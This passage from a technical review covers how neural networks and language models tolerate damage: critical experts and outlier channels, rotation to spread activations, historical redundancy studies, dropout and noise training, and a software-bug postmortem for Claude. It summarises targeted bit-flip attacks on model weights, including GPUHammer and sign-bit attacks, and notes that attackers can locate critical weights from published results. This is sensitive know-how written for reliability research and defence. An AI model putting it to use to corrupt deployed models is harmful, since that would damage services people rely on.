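Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their subnetworks, called experts, for each token, which made them more tolerant of random memory faults in tests by Huang and colleagues. But in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a few experts are indispensable because they generate the model's massive activations. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three such experts out of 6,144, and Mixtral-8x7B has one out of 256.

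Removing the three critical experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its average score on nine tests from 70.2 to 55.0 percent, and its school mathematics score from 89.6 to 42.4. Removing three random experts did not change its scores on average over five runs. Three experts chosen at random have a 0.15 percent chance of including a critical one, so five such runs would almost certainly not have revealed the weakness.

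DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, fared worse. Without its ten critical experts, its average score on difficult science, mathematics and programming tests fell from 75.6 to 1.8 percent, while its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. OLMo-7B, by contrast, had ruined perplexity but fairly good test scores, so neither measure can replace the other. A modest rise in perplexity may be harmless in a one-word answer but ruin an answer thousands of tokens long, where errors accumulate.

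An expert contains millions of weights, so a bit flip does much less damage than these deletions. The deletions more closely resemble a machine failing to load part of a file, or a system that spreads its experts over many chips losing one of those chips.

### Why an outlier channel makes a bit flip dangerous

The 26 collapses in 500 trials described in the previous section come from *Rotated Robustness*, which connects outlier channels with hardware faults. *Rotated Robustness* used OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, and flipped each bit of its main weight tables with a probability of 3 in 10,000, or about 200,000 flips per trial. The intact model had a perplexity of 25. A trial counted as a collapse if perplexity passed 100, and the worst trial reached 6,442.

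The researchers narrowed down the flips in representative collapsed trials until they found single flips that caused a collapse on their own. These flips all hit weights fed by the same outlier channel, number 706 of 768 in one layer. Its activations reach about 6, while those of the surrounding channels mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. The researchers did not trace all 26 collapses, so others may have had different causes.

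The reason follows from the weighted sum behind each output of a layer, where x stands for an activation and w for a weight:

y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

If a fault changes one weight wⱼ by Δw and leaves everything else alone, the output changes by

Δy = xⱼ · Δw

Suppose a bit flip changes a weight by 0.5. The output is off by 0.1 if the weight's channel has an activation of 0.2, but by 3 if the activation is 6, which may be far outside the range that later layers normally receive. Any weight on an outlier channel is therefore dangerous, even if its own value is ordinary, and the channel feeds one weight for every output of the layer.

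In OPT-125M, one flip of this kind raised perplexity from 25 to 2,480. A similar single flip raised perplexity from 5.18 to 21,800 in Llama-2-7B and from 6.13 to 428,000 in Qwen2.5-7B. In both of these larger models, the damaged weight belonged to the channel with the largest activations in its layer.

If each collapse comes from one critical bit, OPT-125M's 5.2 percent collapse rate implies that an average of 0.053 critical bits were hit per trial. Dividing by the flip probability gives about 180 critical bits out of 680 million. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed in 3.4 percent of trials, which implies about 115 critical bits out of 52 billion. The true numbers may be lower, since some flips may cause a collapse only in a model that other flips have already weakened.

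At one flip per 10¹² bits, an 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B would collapse this way about once in nine billion periods. For memory in ordinary use, this weakness is therefore negligible compared with that of the top exponent bits in 16-bit weights. It matters when error rates are very high, as in memory running at reduced voltage, or when an attacker chooses which bit to flip.

### Spreading the channel by rotation

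If the danger comes from one channel having such large activations, spreading those activations over many channels should reduce it. A rotation does this without changing what the layer computes. Let X be the table of activations, W the table of weights and Q a rotation, which is a table with the property that QQᵀ leaves everything unchanged. Then

XW = X(QQᵀ)W = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The software computes the rotated weights QᵀW once, in advance, and stores them in place of W. While the model runs, the software rotates the activations before each multiplication. The output is unchanged apart from rounding.

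Each step of the rotation takes a pair of channels and replaces their values a and b with (a+b)/√2 and (a−b)/√2, so a pair holding 6 and 0 becomes a pair holding 4.24 each. A second round spreads the 6 over four channels at 3 each. After nine rounds, 512 channels each hold 6/√512, or about 0.27, which is close to the ordinary range. Changing a weight by 0.5 now causes an error of 0.13 from this source instead of 3, though contributions from other channels still add to it or cancel part of it.

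The sum of the squared activations stays the same, so a weight change of fixed size at a random position has the same mean squared effect on the output as before. Only the extremes disappear. This is the distinction between average and maximum curvature from the section on spreading information.

*Rotated Robustness* repeated the random-flip test on four other models, with 1,000 trials each and the same flip probability.

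| Model | Flips per trial | Collapses without rotation | Worst perplexity without rotation | Worst perplexity with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.9 million | 2 | 226 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 | 12.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 | 8.4 |

No rotated model collapsed in 1,000 trials, but that result is still compatible with a collapse rate of up to 0.3 percent. Judging by collapses alone, only Qwen2.5-7B clearly improved. The worst perplexities are stronger evidence of improvement because they fell sharply in all four models.

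Rotation also helped against chosen flips. Without protection, between 2 and 18 chosen flips pushed perplexity above 100 in each of eight models. With rotation, six of the models stayed below that threshold through all 100 flips tested, while OPT-125M exceeded it after 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B after 99. To reproduce the effect of the three verified single flips in the rotated models, an attacker would have to change 1,906 bits in OPT-125M, 6,133 in Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 in Llama-2-7B. A different attack on the rotated models might need fewer changes.

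### Does spreading cause the tolerance?

Most evidence for the benefits of distributed representation comes from comparing different networks, or one network before and after training, so other differences could explain the results. This experiment comes closer to isolating the cause because the rotated and original models compute the same function with the same number of weights, and flips occur at the same rate in both. The models differ in how much they concentrate large activations in a few channels.

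In a control experiment, the researchers kept the rotation's structure and amount of mixing but assigned channels to it at random, so an outlier channel might get only light mixing. After 100 chosen bit flips, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.31 with the proper assignment and 181,000 with the random one. The proper assignment did better in all 12 settings tested. A standard rotation that mixes every channel thoroughly, designed for quantization rather than fault tolerance, also prevented every collapse under random flips. Both results suggest that the protection comes from spreading out the outlier channels.

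Some of the gain may instead come from bit flips changing the weights by less after rotation. Rotation evens out the weights as well as the activations, and the software quantizes the weights again afterwards. If the largest weight in a group becomes smaller, so does the scale, and a flip in the top bit then changes the weight by less. That would also be an effect of spreading, but on the weights rather than the activations.

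The tests also show that the original claim about distributed representation is incomplete. Spreading knowledge across many weights isn't enough to protect a network if its computation concentrates its largest values in one place. These models store their knowledge across billions of weights, and Qwen2.5-7B still collapsed in 34 trials.

### What rotation costs and leaves exposed

Rotation needs no retraining. In the four models timed on a current NVIDIA processor, processing the prompt took 5 to 14 percent longer with rotation, and generating each token took 0.5 to 10 percent longer. Rotation increased storage by 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

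*Rotated Robustness* protects only the 8-bit weights of the main layers. It leaves out several other kinds of stored number:

- **Quantization scales**, the shared multipliers discussed earlier. Here each one covers all the weights for one output.
- **Normalization parameters.** These multiply each channel by its own learned number. Doing this before a rotation gives a different result from doing it afterwards, so the same trick does not work.
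- **Embeddings**, the table that turns each token into its first list of activations.
- **The rotation's own settings**, which record the order, depth and signs of the mixing.

The experiments do not cover 16-bit floating-point weights either. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 adds more than 32,000 to it. Even when multiplied by an activation of only 0.27, that change produces an error of almost 9,000, so spreading the activations would not help much.

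### Damage chosen by an attacker

*Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) compared flipping random bits with flipping chosen bits in the quantized weights of ResNet-18, an image classifier. Flipping 100 random bits did not significantly reduce accuracy, but flipping chosen bits could make the network useless.

In the same year, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, examined single bit flips in the 32-bit weights of 19 image classifiers. Most of the classifiers had at least one bit whose flip destroyed over 90 percent of their accuracy. They also estimated that 40 to 50 percent of all weights contained a bit whose flip would remove more than 10 percent of the accuracy. The harm comes from the enormous value that a flipped exponent bit produces, which almost any positive weight can take on, and not from the network depending on a few important weights. If nearly half the weights have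 one dangerous bit in 32, more than 1 percent of random flips would do serious harm, so even a modest random test should find this weakness.

*GPUHammer* (2025) reports that bit flips in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics processor reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80 percent. In one test, a single flip cut an image model's accuracy from 80 to 0.1 percent, according to SecurityWeek. NVIDIA confirmed the findings. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers find GPU vulnerability with catastrophic effects* explains that the flip changed the exponent of a weight, which fits the results from 2019.

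Limits on the size of weights or activations can remove a large class of failures, but a few chosen sign flips can still bring a network down. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) showed this in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* by flipping only sign bits, which leaves the size of each weight unchanged. Two flips removed 99.8 percent of the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and two flips in the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking took its accuracy from 78 percent to zero. Random flips were far less damaging. Across 48 image classifiers, as many as 100,000 of them caused no consistent loss of accuracy in many of the designs.

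Newer language models are also vulnerable to bit flips. *TFL* (2026) cites earlier work in which one flip severely damaged models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, and an attack that made a model give fluent but wrong answers. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes flips that cause mixture-of-experts models to generate text without stopping, which ties up the computer. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* concludes that a drop in accuracy does not fully describe a flip's effects. An accuracy test would reveal the severely damaged models and the fluent wrong answers, but it could miss endless generation if it ignores the length of the output.

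### The comparison with hubs

Other kinds of networks also tolerate random losses but are vulnerable to targeted ones. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási studied networks in which most nodes have few links and a few hubs have very many, as in the internet and the web. In a simulated network of this type, removing 5 percent of the nodes at random left the typical distance between the remaining nodes unchanged, while removing the 5 percent with the most links doubled it. Random losses seldom hit a hub because most nodes are not hubs.

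Critical experts and outlier channels both fit this description well. The simulation also included networks with evenly distributed links, where losing the best-connected nodes had much the same effect as losing random ones. But the distance grew steadily in both cases, so these networks tolerated random failure less well than the ones with hubs. Rotating a language model has a similar effect on its channels, because it removes the points where a loss would do the most damage and leaves the mean squared error from a random weight change the same.

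The comparison does not extend to finding the hubs. Anyone with a map of a network can find its hubs by counting links, but in a neural network every unit in a layer usually has the same number of connections. A critical weight may be neither large nor visibly unusual in any other way, because its importance depends on the activations it multiplies and on how later layers use the result.

### What to look for

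Sorting weights by size is the easiest way to screen a model, but the five unaffected models in the replication suggest that it can miss all the important weights. Sorting by gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as a weight changes, can also miss important weights. In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) multiplied each weight by its gradient to estimate how the loss responds to a proportional change in the weight. In Llama-3.2-3B, deleting about 1,500 weights with extreme scores, or one in two million, brought performance close to zero on most of the tests. Deleting the same number of weights chosen by size alone or gradient alone did much less harm.

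Llama-3.2-3B is also one of the five models in which Subramanian and colleagues deleted the two largest weights without effect. The model does have a tiny critical set of weights, but finding it takes a better method. Most of the weights that Datta and colleagues deleted were in the last layers, while super weights are mainly in early ones, so a search limited to early activation spikes would probably miss many of the weights in Datta's set. Testing one weight at a time might not reveal them either, since the damage may require deleting many together. The score is an approximation for small changes, and deleting a weight changes it by 100 percent, so each candidate set needs to be tested by deleting it.

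Running more random trials is not a practical way to find the critical bits. If Qwen2.5-7B has 115 of them among 52 billion, a tester would need over a billion single-flip trials for a 95 percent chance of hitting one. A better plan is to record the activations on varied texts, list the channels and tokens with extreme values, and inject faults into the weights that create or receive them. For a mixture-of-experts model, the tester should also remove each expert that produces extreme activations. Not all of these experts will matter, since Su and colleagues found that some experts in the final layers had large activations but were much less important.

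Deleting candidate weights is not a severe enough test on its own, because flipping a weight's sign changes it by twice as much as removing it, and flipping an exponent bit can change it by far more. Testers therefore also need to inject the faults that each weight's number format allows. Quantization scales, normalization parameters and the component that selects experts need the same tests because each affects many calculations. There are few enough of these parameters that a tester can cover them far more thoroughly than the main weights.

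The tests need to include long written answers as well as perplexity and multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek-R1 without its critical experts would look only slightly damaged on perplexity, and OLMo-7B without two of its super weights would look usable on ARC-Easy.

Some findings carry over from one version of a model to the next. Yu and colleagues found that super weights stay in the same positions after a model is fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Su and colleagues found the same for critical experts. An assessor can therefore start from published results for the base model, and so can an attacker if that model is public.

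## Designing and training networks to tolerate damage

Rotating outlier channels makes a finished network less fragile. Designers can also build in tolerance earlier by choosing how to arrange the layers or train the network. Engineers turned to these methods around 1990, when tests showed that ordinary training does not guarantee tolerance.

### What the tests around 1990 found

*Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks* reports that ordinary layered networks and radial basis function networks, in which each unit responds only to inputs near one point, differed markedly in how well they withstood faults. Tolerance also depended on the training algorithm and even on the network's initial state. Brains lose neurons without obvious harm, but the paper rejects the assumption, made by many engineers, that artificial networks would cope equally well because they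 too have many simple units.

*Fault-tolerance characteristics of neural networks* adds that two networks can behave identically when intact but differ significantly in reliability when hardware faults corrupt their stored weights. Testing the intact networks would not reveal which one is fragile. Bolt's doctoral thesis, *Fault tolerance in artificial neural networks* (1992), is about whether neural networks are inherently fault tolerant, the question in its subtitle.

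Training does not account for damage because backpropagation, the standard method, adjusts each weight to reduce the error of the intact network. If one set of weights relies on a single unit and another spreads the same work over a hundred, both have the same error, so training does not favor the second.

Some of the disagreement in this period was about definitions. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015) review the conflicting findings in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* and distinguish graceful degradation from fault tolerance, which requires a system to keep operating properly after a fault. A network can easily degrade gracefully without being fault tolerant.

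Phatak and Koren (1995), in *Complete and Partial Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Neural Nets*, worked out how much extra hardware the stricter property requires. They copied the hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. Suppose one hidden unit determines a yes-or-no answer by sending +1 or −1. With two copies, a copy stuck at the wrong value cancels the good one, leaving a total of zero. With three, the two good copies outweigh the bad one. Phatak and Koren proved that less than threefold redundancy cannot cover every possible single fault.

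Most of Phatak and Koren's networks needed far more than three copies to tolerate all single faults, because an answer often depends on a small difference between large contributions. If the correct total is +0.2 and a stuck unit can shift it by 2, the correct totals from all the copies must add up to more than 2, which takes eleven copies of the layer. For most networks, Phatak and Koren found it better to build the whole network three times and take a majority vote. Partial tolerance required much less duplication, since the networks already tolerated many single faults without any copies, and the first copy brought the largest improvement.

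Copying every unit equally is also wasteful. Kulakov and colleagues describe an algorithm by Chiu and colleagues that estimates how much each unit matters, removes the least important units and duplicates the most important ones.

### Tolerance of one fault can mean weakness to another

Many early tests simulated damage by deleting weights or units. Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, pointed out that a broken unit in an analog circuit may instead stick at one of the supply voltages, which can cause a much larger error than a unit that outputs nothing. They proposed using significantly more hidden units and limiting how much each could contribute. The worst-case bounds discussed earlier lead to the same design.

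A change that protects a network against one type of fault can make it more vulnerable to another. In *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks* (1989), Carter, Rudolph and Nucci studied a network in which each input switches on a fixed number of weights and the output is their sum. Neighbouring inputs share some of these weights, and the more they share, the more the network generalizes. Greater generalization made the network less sensitive to lost weights but more sensitive to weights stuck at their maximum.

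Simple arithmetic explains both results. If 10 weights together produce an output of 1, each contributes about 0.1, but if 100 weights produce it, each contributes only 0.01, so losing one matters less. But a weight stuck at 1 raises the output by almost 1 in either case, and in the network with more sharing it makes the output wrong for more inputs.

### Parallel paths in residual networks

The arrangement of the layers can make an even larger difference than the number of units. In a plain deep network, each layer receives only the output of the previous one. In a residual network, the input of each block of layers also bypasses the block, and the network adds it to the block's output:

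output = x + f(x)

A residual block outputs x + f(x), where x is its input and f(x) is what the block computes. Deleting the block sets f(x) to zero, but x still reaches the next block. In a plain network, a layer outputs only f(x), so deleting it leaves nothing useful to pass on.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers from trained networks that sorted small photographs into ten classes. Deleting any one layer from a plain network with 15 layers reduced its accuracy to chance level. In a residual network with 110 layers, arranged in 54 blocks, deleting a block made no noticeable difference unless it was one of the few that reduce the resolution of the image, and even then the effect was modest. The researchers had not used dropout of layers or any other special training to prepare the network for the loss.

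Veit and colleagues explain the result by counting paths. Information can go through each block or around it, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting a block removes half of them. Deleting ten of the 54 blocks leaves about one path in a thousand, yet the error rate stayed around 20 percent, compared with 90 percent for random guessing. The error rose smoothly both when they deleted more blocks at random and when they shuffled the order of the blocks.

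Path length explains better than the number of paths why losing half of them is harmless. In the network with 110 layers, most of the training signal came through paths that were 10 to 34 layers long, or about 5 to 17 blocks. A path through 5 of the 54 blocks has a 9 percent chance of including a given block, and one through 17 has a 31 percent chance. Deleting a block therefore cuts half of all paths but only about a tenth to a third of those that carried most of the training signal.

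The bypass protects against a missing contribution but not against a wrong one. If a fault makes f(x) enormous, the addition passes that value on, and the later bypasses carry it towards the output. *A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning* (2024) cites experiments by Nguyen and colleagues in which the accuracy of ResNet-18, a classifier that is also a residual network, fell significantly when a few critical intermediate outputs were stuck at fixed values.

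### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

Current language models use the same bypass. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights and 12 to 48 layers. They tested the altered models on a million tokens of text without retraining them. When the changes were away from the first and last layers, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers lost less accuracy. Swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one.

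Deleting or swapping the first layer, however, was catastrophic in every model, and the models then spread their predictions thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer extends the table that turns tokens into numbers, so without it every later layer receives input unlike anything in training. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in the Pythia models, while GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. A design with parallel paths can therefore still have a single point of failure where all the paths begin or end.

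GPT-2 was the more tolerant family overall. Lad and colleagues suspect this is because its developers trained it with dropout and because each of its layers holds fewer weights, so deleting one removes less. Their experiments do not separate these two causes.

These measurements concern one token at a time, so they understate how much damage changes a full answer. If each token has a 95 percent chance of staying the same, and changes are independent, a 100-token answer has only a 0.6 percent chance of being unchanged. Many changes would be harmless, such as swapping one synonym for another, but a changed digit in a calculation would not be. This fits the earlier finding that Llama-3.2-1B lost much of its mathematical ability after a single block was removed.

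### Later layers that compensate

Parallel paths let information bypass a missing layer. In language models, later layers also change what they compute when an earlier layer is removed, without any retraining. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed one attention layer at a time and found that a later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the correct token. The effect appeared in models trained without dropout, so it does not require training with parts of the network disabled.

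In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from several families of models. Later layers compensated for the loss in all of them, but only partially on average. The amount of compensation varied widely between prompts, and on some prompts the later layers overcorrected.

Part of the recovery comes from normalization, a step that rescales the activations to a standard size before the final prediction. When a component is missing, the sum of the components' outputs is often smaller, so normalization enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda found that this alone could restore up to 30 percent of the lost component's direct effect. Another part comes from small groups of units that normally weaken a prediction but weaken it less when the component is gone.

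This kind of compensation is too irregular to serve as a safety margin. It also depends on later layers, so it can't help much with damage near the output, where Huang and colleagues found faults most harmful.

### Why damage to one half is better than damage to both

Redundant parts help only if the damage leaves one of them in good condition. For example, neurologists have long known that removing the front of one temporal lobe, a region involved in knowing what words and objects mean, often has little effect on standard tests of meaning, while partial loss on both sides causes severe impairment. Patients with one-sided damage still took two to three times as long as healthy people to answer, and they made errors on harder tests.

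Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues (2013), in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, reproduced the difference in a simulated network with two pools of hidden units. The network learned the names, appearance and descriptions of 48 objects. The researchers then cut the same total number of connections either from one pool or equally from both. In all ten trained networks, accuracy fell quickly when the damage was split between the pools, while losing one pool completely did relatively little harm.

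Their mathematical analysis explains why. In an intact network, an object's name and its picture produce matching patterns in the hidden units. Let the match be 1 when the patterns agree perfectly, and let R be the fraction of a pool's connections that survive. Cutting connections has two effects on that pool. The match between its two patterns falls to R, because each pattern loses different parts. The pool's weight in the overall comparison also falls to R, because both patterns become weaker. With two equal pools, the overall match is the weighted average

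(R₁ × R₁ + R₂ × R₂) / (R₁ + R₂)

| Connections lost in total | Match if one pool takes all the damage | Match if both share it equally |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When one pool takes all the damage, the match falls at first and then recovers. It is worst when that pool has lost about 59 percent of its connections, because the pool's patterns are then badly distorted but still strong enough to interfere. As the loss continues, the damaged pool becomes inactive and the intact one determines the result. Schapiro and colleagues saw the same dip and recovery in a simulated network without feedback connections.

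This is a reason to build two halves that can each do the whole job and to keep them on separate chips, so that one failing chip damages only one half. It is also a reason to switch off a half known to be badly damaged. The same reasoning explains why the chip Zhang and colleagues tested did much better when it skipped its faulty units than when it used their results.

Schapiro and colleagues think that separation between the pools matters for this benefit in networks with feedback. In the main simulation, units had 90 percent of the possible connections within their pool, but only 10 percent of those between pools. The analysis also assumes that damage weakens a pool's signal. A pool that sends huge wrong values would gain influence instead of losing it.

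### Training with missing units

Designers can also train networks in a way that penalizes dependence on a few units. In 1990, Séquin and Clay proposed training networks with random faults, and *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks* reports that intermittent faults of this kind during training greatly improved fault tolerance.

Dropout, now a common training method, works in much the same way, although developers use it mainly to stop a network from memorizing its training examples. At each training step, the software switches off each hidden unit with a set probability, often one half, and scales up the remaining activations to keep the average total the same. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error of this incomplete network, and makes a new random selection for the next step. After training, all the units stay on.

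For a single output that adds up contributions c₁ to cₙ, the average squared error during dropout is

(target − sum of the cᵢ)² + p/(1−p) × sum of the cᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary error, and the second is a penalty for concentrated contributions. Suppose the target is 1 and p is one half. The penalty is 1 if one unit supplies the whole output, but only 0.01 if a hundred units supply 0.01 each. Dropout therefore encourages the network to spread the output across many units. The same sum of squares appeared earlier in the variance formula for networks whose units fail at random. C4DT's *Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* describes adding a penalty based on that formula directly to the training loss, which avoids injecting faults.

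Dropout adds very little computation to each training step, but training usually needs more steps. It trains a network to work when some units output nothing, but there is little evidence that it makes physical hardware reliable. In *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, Senysh and Bychkov (2025) put each unit of a small network on its own microcontroller, at a cost of about $2 to $5 per unit. They state that the network keeps its accuracy when up to 15 percent of its units fail, which is only three of its 20 hidden units. They prove that losing a unit changes the output by a bounded amount on average, but this is also true of many networks trained without dropout. The separate coordinator that collects the results is a single point of failure unless the designer duplicates it.

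### Training with misfiring units

A faulty unit may also send the opposite of its correct value. In *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, Judd and Munro trained small networks with this fault. Each network had to transmit which of several inputs was active through a layer of unreliable units. With eight inputs and 30 hidden units, networks trained at higher rates of misfiring performed better when units misfired in testing. Training also converged faster with low misfiring rates, from 5 to 15 percent, than with none.

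The hidden units had learned something close to an error-correcting code. In such a code, each item has its own string of pluses and minuses, and the distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. If every pair of strings differs in at least seven positions, a string with any three errors is still closer to its original than to any other string. Ordinary backpropagation left the strings closer together than they needed to be. Training with misfires increased both the average and the minimum distance between them.

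The code suited the faults used in training. Judd and Munro also studied six hidden units in two groups of three, with at most one misfire in each group. The network can store four items by giving each group three copies of one digit: 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111. But 100100 is a damaged version of 000000, while 110000 is a damaged version of 111000. An output unit that only adds up its inputs and applies a threshold can't sort all such cases correctly. When Judd and Munro inserted an extra layer of two units, the network learned to decode the strings, but the extra layer had to be free of faults.

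### Training with noise on the weights

Dropout and misfires affect whole units, but networks can also be trained to tolerate small errors in individual weights. At each training step, the software adds a small random number to every weight, computes the error with these noisy weights, and applies the correction to the original weights. Murray and Edwards analysed this method for analog chips in the early 1990s. They predicted that it would improve fault tolerance, performance on new examples and the course of training, and simulations on two classification problems supported these predictions.

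The expansion of the loss from the section on spreading information shows what the noise does. If each weight receives independent noise with variance σ², the average loss is approximately

L(w) + ½σ² · tr(H)

Training on this average reduces both the loss and the trace, which is the total curvature. The network ends up in a flatter region, where small random errors raise the loss less. The penalty has no separate term for the largest curvature, λmax, so a network can still have a few steep directions that an attacker could use. Training with small noise also doesn't prepare a network for a flipped exponent bit.

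### Training with random bit errors

Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, trained image classifiers for chips that save energy by running their memory at low voltage. Lower voltage makes more bits flip. Their method combines three measures:

1. Store the weights as low-precision integers, in a format chosen to limit the effect of a flip.
2. Clip the weights to a narrow range during training.
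3. At each training step, flip random bits in a copy of the weights, and use the errors of both the clean and the damaged network to adjust the weights.

Weight clipping alone gave much of the benefit. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 1 if the format covers −1 to 1, but by only 0.1 if the format covers −0.1 to 0.1. The network still has to produce a strong signal for the right class, so it learns to combine many small weights instead of relying on a few large ones.

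On small photographs like those Veit and colleagues used, the method cut energy use by about 20 percent while accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point. Cutting energy use by 30 percent lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points, even with 4-bit weights. Running both a clean and a damaged copy roughly doubles the computation for each training step, but the finished network needs no extra computation.

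Tolerance carried over to different voltages and to error patterns measured on real memory chips, but not when the researchers trained on one fixed pattern of errors, because the network then learned to work around those particular bits. Such training can be used for a chip whose exact faults are known, but it gives little assurance about other chips. The results also depend on the integer format. In float16, a single flip can turn 0.5 into 32,768, and no amount of training will enable the other weights to compensate for an error that large.

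### Language models on analog hardware

Analog chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device and multiply by passing current through it. This saves energy, but the conductances are never exactly right, so networks on these chips normally run with noisy weights. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel and colleagues (2025) adapted existing language models, including Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, to this hardware. They trained each model further to imitate its original version, while adding noise to the weights and limiting the precision of each layer's inputs and outputs.

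Under simulated analog noise, the adapted models performed about as well as versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations on ordinary digital hardware. The adaptation therefore requires further training and loses roughly as much accuracy as such low precision does. The adapted models also performed well when quantized for digital chips. Analog noise and quantization both introduce small errors across all the weights, so tolerance to a different kind of fault, such as a device stuck at an extreme value, needs to be tested separately.

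### Recovery by retraining

Once a network has been damaged, the remaining option is to retrain it. Hinton and Sejnowski describe the classic result in *Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines*. When a damaged word-reading network from 1986 was retrained on some of its words, it also recovered words left out of the retraining.

A modern reproduction found a much weaker effect. cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading* trained a network of similar size on 20 words by backpropagation, set half its weights to zero and retrained it on 18 of the words. Across 30 runs, average accuracy on the digits encoding the other two words' meanings rose from 80.5 to 82.5 percent. Individual runs ranged from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 15. The average gain is less than two standard errors from zero, so chance could explain it.

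Retraining for 200 rounds instead of 50 turned the average gain of 2 points into a loss of 5, because the network fitted the 18 words at the expense of the other two. There was also no recovery when the meanings had no features in common. Retraining on "cat" can help with "dog" only if the two share weights for a common feature, such as being an animal.

The type of damage probably explains part of the gap between the two experiments. The noise used in 1986 changed every weight slightly, so retraining could move the weights back towards their old values, which worked for all 20 words. In the reproduction, the deleted weights stayed at zero, and the network had to find a new solution using only the 18 words. The two experiments also used different learning methods, and cybertronai suggests that the original one favours distributed representations more strongly.

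Retraining on all the training data is more dependable. In simulations by Schapiro and colleagues, networks that practised on all 48 objects between rounds of damage kept more of their accuracy. This requires the training data, enough computing power and a way to detect damage. For a flipped bit in memory, reloading a correct copy of the weights is quicker and restores the network exactly. Retraining makes more sense for permanent faults, such as broken units in a chip, where the old weights no longer produce the old results. After retraining, engineers have to measure the network's damage tolerance again.

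### The methods compared

*Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023) reviews 220 articles on analysing and strengthening deep networks and classifies them partly by the faults they assume. The table below classifies the methods in this section the same way.

| Method | Damage covered | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying hidden units | any single stuck unit, with enough copies | at least three times the units, usually far more | proof and small networks (Phatak and Koren) |
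| Limiting each unit's contribution | units stuck at full output | significantly more units | analog function approximation (Clay and Sequin) |
| Residual connections | missing or reordered layers, except at the ends | very little extra computation | image classifiers (Veit and colleagues) and language models (Lad and colleagues) |
| Compensation by later layers | missing attention layers or heads, in part | none | language models (McGrath and colleagues; Rushing and Nanda) |
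| Separate redundant halves | lost connections confined to one half | a second half able to do the job | analysis and small networks (Schapiro and colleagues) |
| Dropout | silent units | more training steps | the penalty formula; weak hardware evidence (Senysh and Bychkov) |
| Training with misfires | units that send the opposite value | spare hidden units; an extra reliable layer if faults are correlated | very small networks (Judd and Munro) |
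| Noise on the weights | small errors in many weights | noise at every training step | analysis and two classification tasks (Murray and Edwards) |
| Random bit errors and clipping | random flips in low-precision integer weights | about 1 to 2.5 points of accuracy; about twice the training computation | image classifiers and measured chip errors (Stutz and colleagues) |
| Adaptation to analog noise | imprecise weights and low-precision signals | further training; accuracy similar to 4-bit weights | language models in simulation (Büchel and colleagues) |
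| Retraining after damage | permanent faults that have already occurred | data, computing power and new tests | strong on all items, unreliable for items left out (Schapiro and colleagues; cybertronai) |

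## Protecting a network and detecting hidden damage in operation

When a program crashes, its operators know that something has failed. Damage is harder to notice in a network that loses accuracy gradually, because the network keeps producing answers and most of them still look normal. With enough spare capacity, a network can be damaged without losing any accuracy. As the image classifier VGG-11 lost units, an operator monitoring only its accuracy would have had no warning before the network broke down.

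### Six weeks of degraded answers

Software faults can stay hidden in the same way. In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain about poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem to three bugs in the software that ran the models, whose weights were intact.

The first bug, on August 5, sent about 0.8 percent of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The second, on August 25, was a wrong setting that gave high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program an obvious syntax error. The third came from new code for choosing the next token. To save time, the code found the most probable tokens by an approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. An older workaround had masked this fault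 until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

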